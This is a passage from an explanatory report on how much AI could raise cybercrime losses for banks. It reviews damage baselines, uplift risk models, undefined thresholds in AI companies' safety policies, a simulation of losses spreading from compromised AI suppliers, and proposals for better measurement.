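To turn a ratio into money, researchers need to know how much attacks cost before AI. Published estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 of them and arrived at its own estimate of about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About $200 billion of that is individuals' losses, another $200 billion is businesses' losses and clean-up costs, and the remaining $100 billion is extra spending on security.

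If that is right, AI would need to raise cybercrime by only 20% to add $100 billion a year, or by 0.2% to add $1 billion. Nobody could see either increase directly in the data, because victims under-report attacks, countries count them differently, and even a 20% rise is much smaller than the uncertainty in the total. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest also looking for other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in how many people fraud operations employ.

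The estimate is a poor baseline for banks because it covers all kinds of victims and includes a lot of fraud that doesn't involve breaking into anything. It also counts security spending as damage, so the total would rise if banks spent more because they feared AI, even if attacks did not increase.

Anterola and colleagues used the $500 billion figure as the baseline for a second risk model, published in July 2026. They estimated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in losses if anyone could use it through a public service. The estimate scales with the baseline, so it would be about $14 billion at the bottom of the baseline's confidence interval and $136 billion at the top.

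The researchers set the other inputs themselves and present the result as an illustration rather than a forecast. The result leaves out any benefit to defenders. Nearly three-quarters of the extra losses come from simple, common attacks such as fraudulent emails, where the researchers think AI defences are most mature. If these defences prevented half of those losses, the total would fall to about $43 billion.

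Their calculations show that, to keep the extra losses below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service would give them. Nobody has published evidence that identity checks, monitoring and refusals achieve that.

### Safety policies that don't define "material"

Most leading AI companies have a safety policy listing the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) compares the parts of these policies that cover hacking. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, beyond what public research and tools already provide. Microsoft's policy refers to "meaningful uplift" and Google's to "sufficient uplift", and none of the three policies attaches a number to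 its phrase.

Unless the threshold is a number, two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. The 3.6-fold rise in the invented example sounds material, but a company could argue that $52 million spread across many banks is not. The baseline also changes if a company compares each new model only with the tools already available.

A few companies have used numerical thresholds. Magic, which develops AI for programming, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert to find zero-days or break into critical infrastructure. In an early version of its policy, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled attackers' productivity on important tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and the researchers could not find out why.

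Counting attempts can understate the risk. In the invented example, each group makes 1.6 times as many attempts with AI. If we measured productivity by attempts, the model would fall below OpenAI's old threshold, even though expected losses more than tripled.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' policies and scored all of them below 25% on defining how much risk the companies would accept. The researchers were at SaferAI, which promotes numerical risk models, so the low scores partly reflect the group's own idea of a good policy. But their complaint that the policies use words such as "severe" without a measurable meaning is easy to check.

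In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" under its policy and added safeguards. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, because the company had dropped an unfinished one in February. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from the public. A company can therefore be careful without a threshold, but outsiders then have little basis for predicting what it will do with the next model.

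Anterola and colleagues propose that every company, at a minimum, strengthen a model's safeguards once it completes The Last Ones, AISI's first range, within a fixed token limit and a preset number of attempts. The leading models passed that threshold months ago, so it no longer distinguishes between them. It could still be useful for open-weight models, since those AISI has reported on had not finished the range.

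Legal thresholds may miss much of the harm to banks. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The 36 thefts in the invented example would not meet that definition, and neither would the $81 million Bangladesh Bank theft.

### When losses spread between banks

The models described so far add up separate attacks, so they miss the damage banks pass on to each other. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, September 2026) models what might happen after an attacker compromised a company that supplies many banks with AI services such as fraud screening. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells this kind of software to banks.

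The model has four layers: 60 suppliers, 220 banks, 1,400 financial links between the banks, and the banks' customers. All are artificial. Each simulation starts with one compromised supplier. Every day, the compromise has a 10% chance of spreading from an affected supplier to any other supplier that serves one of the same banks, and an affected supplier has an 18% chance of recovering as it installs patches.

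Until a supplier recovers, it can disrupt the banks that use it, especially those that rely heavily on AI. A badly disrupted bank passes losses to other banks through the financial links between them. If a bank's losses exceed a set share of its capital, it fails and causes further losses elsewhere.

Since the data are invented, the relative sizes of the losses mean more than the dollar amounts:

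| What attackers compromise | Banks disrupted at the peak | Loss compared with first row |
|---|---|---|
| One of the most critical suppliers | 128 | 1 |
| The same, with patches taking twice as long | 152 | 1.5 |
| The same, with more links between banks | 141 | 1.3 |
| Two of the most critical suppliers | 187 | 1.9 |
| One moderately critical supplier | 71 | 0.12 |
| One of the least critical suppliers | 12 | 0 |

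The top suppliers were about three times as critical as the middle group on the model's scale, but compromising them caused about eight times the loss. Compromising ten minor suppliers at once disrupted only about 27 banks and caused almost no financial loss. If real banks behave similarly, supervisors should worry most about a few widely used suppliers and how quickly they install patches.

The severity depends largely on the 10% chance of spreading. Epidemiologists use a similar calculation to find how many people each infected person will infect at the start of an outbreak. In this model, each supplier shares a bank with about 41 others:

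new suppliers affected per compromised supplier = 0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 23

A problem tends to spread when the result is above 1, so a result of 23 makes a large outbreak almost certain. If the daily chance were 0.4% instead of 10%, the result would be about 0.9, and most outbreaks would die out. Leytes does not derive the 10% from real incidents. The model also leaves out any authority that can disconnect a supplier, as India's payments body did in the C-Edge attack.

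Leytes warns that "no numerical result" in the paper is a forecast for a real institution. The model also starts after the break-in, so it can't show whether AI makes one more likely. Researchers could use a model like Murray's to estimate how often attackers get into a supplier, and then use Leytes's to estimate what follows. They would first have to replace the AI suppliers with the companies that provide core banking systems and payment connections, and use real data on which banks depend on them.

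### What researchers want to measure next

Aguirre and colleagues, who ran the RAND trial, recommend concentrating on "bottleneck" tasks, where a little help could lead to many more successful attacks. An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. If AI raises the chance of completing an easy step from 80% to 95%, the whole attack succeeds about 1.2 times as often. If it raises the chance of completing a difficult step from 5% to 20%, the attack succeeds four times as often. In a bank theft, the difficult step may be moving the money, which ordinary hacking tests don't cover.

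They also want researchers to agree on common benchmarks, routinely include studies of people working with AI in their testing, and build a shared database that links misuse of AI to attacks. They want regulators to require AI companies to report how much uplift their models provide. These reports would be hard to compare unless companies also had to use the same baseline and state how much uplift they consider material.

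Common benchmarks could conflict with another recommendation, from the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues. Participants wanted tests designed for particular kinds of attack, because general ones are hard to translate into real risk. A reasonable compromise would be to let the tests differ but require the same information about each one, including the token limit, the number of attempts, the tools provided and whether anyone was defending the system.

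Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders but warn that these would cost much more and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. A model that fails against an expert team might succeed against a small bank with one security employee, so testers would need to describe the defenders as carefully as the model.

Sperisen and colleagues also point out that tests that measure only attacks leave out how AI helps defenders. In the invented example, attackers make 2.4 times as many attempts, so better defences would have to cut their success rate from 15% to about 4% to bring losses back to $20 million. Defenders could therefore stop a larger share of attacks than they did before AI and still lose more money.

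Even with better tests, a baseline will become harder to find, because as more attackers use AI, there will be fewer recent attacks made without it. The workshop participants thought researchers might eventually have to rely on trials with volunteers.

The workshop paper also recommends using several risk models instead of looking for a single correct one. Two models' loss estimates might differ tenfold, but both models could still show that faster patching would help more than stricter passwords. A bank could then prioritize patching without settling the dollar figure. Matching results are weaker evidence if the models share assumptions, and some of the same people, including Murray, worked on both the December 2025 model and the workshop paper.

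### What is missing for banks

Researchers have built risk models for other targets, but there appears to be no comparable public model for banks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists reports from July 2026 on attacks against the American power grid and on computer worms that damage data. The power grid report looks at a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, which would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

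None of the nine attacks in Murray's model ends as the Bangladesh Bank theft did, with a fraudulent payment sent through a bank's own payment system. A model of that kind of theft would need separate estimates for getting into the bank, reaching the payment system, getting a payment past the bank's checks and keeping the money. AI might help more with some of these steps than others, and a single success rate would hide those differences.

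The models also have no input for the age of a bank's systems. Age could raise the chance of success if a flaw has no patch, or raise the loss per success if the bank takes longer to restore its accounts. It could also lower the chance of success if the bank isolates the old system well. A model that only labelled systems "old" or "new" would mix these effects, so better inputs would be whether the maker still issues fixes, how long patches take, who can reach the system and how long recovery takes.

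Banks and supervisors already hold some of this information. Banks know how many intrusions they stop and how much money they recover. Supervisors have incident reports, recovery test results and, in Europe, registers of suppliers. Supervisors could combine the figures and publish ranges for groups of similar banks without identifying anyone. Outside researchers could then replace some of their guesses with data.

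Such figures would also let researchers check their models. Failed intrusions, ransomware attacks and stolen payments are probably common enough to forecast a year ahead, whereas nobody can test a forecast of a catastrophe that has not happened. If a model predicted that attempted intrusions at a group of banks would double in 2027 and they rose by only 10%, researchers would know to revise its estimate of volume uplift before anyone relied on it.
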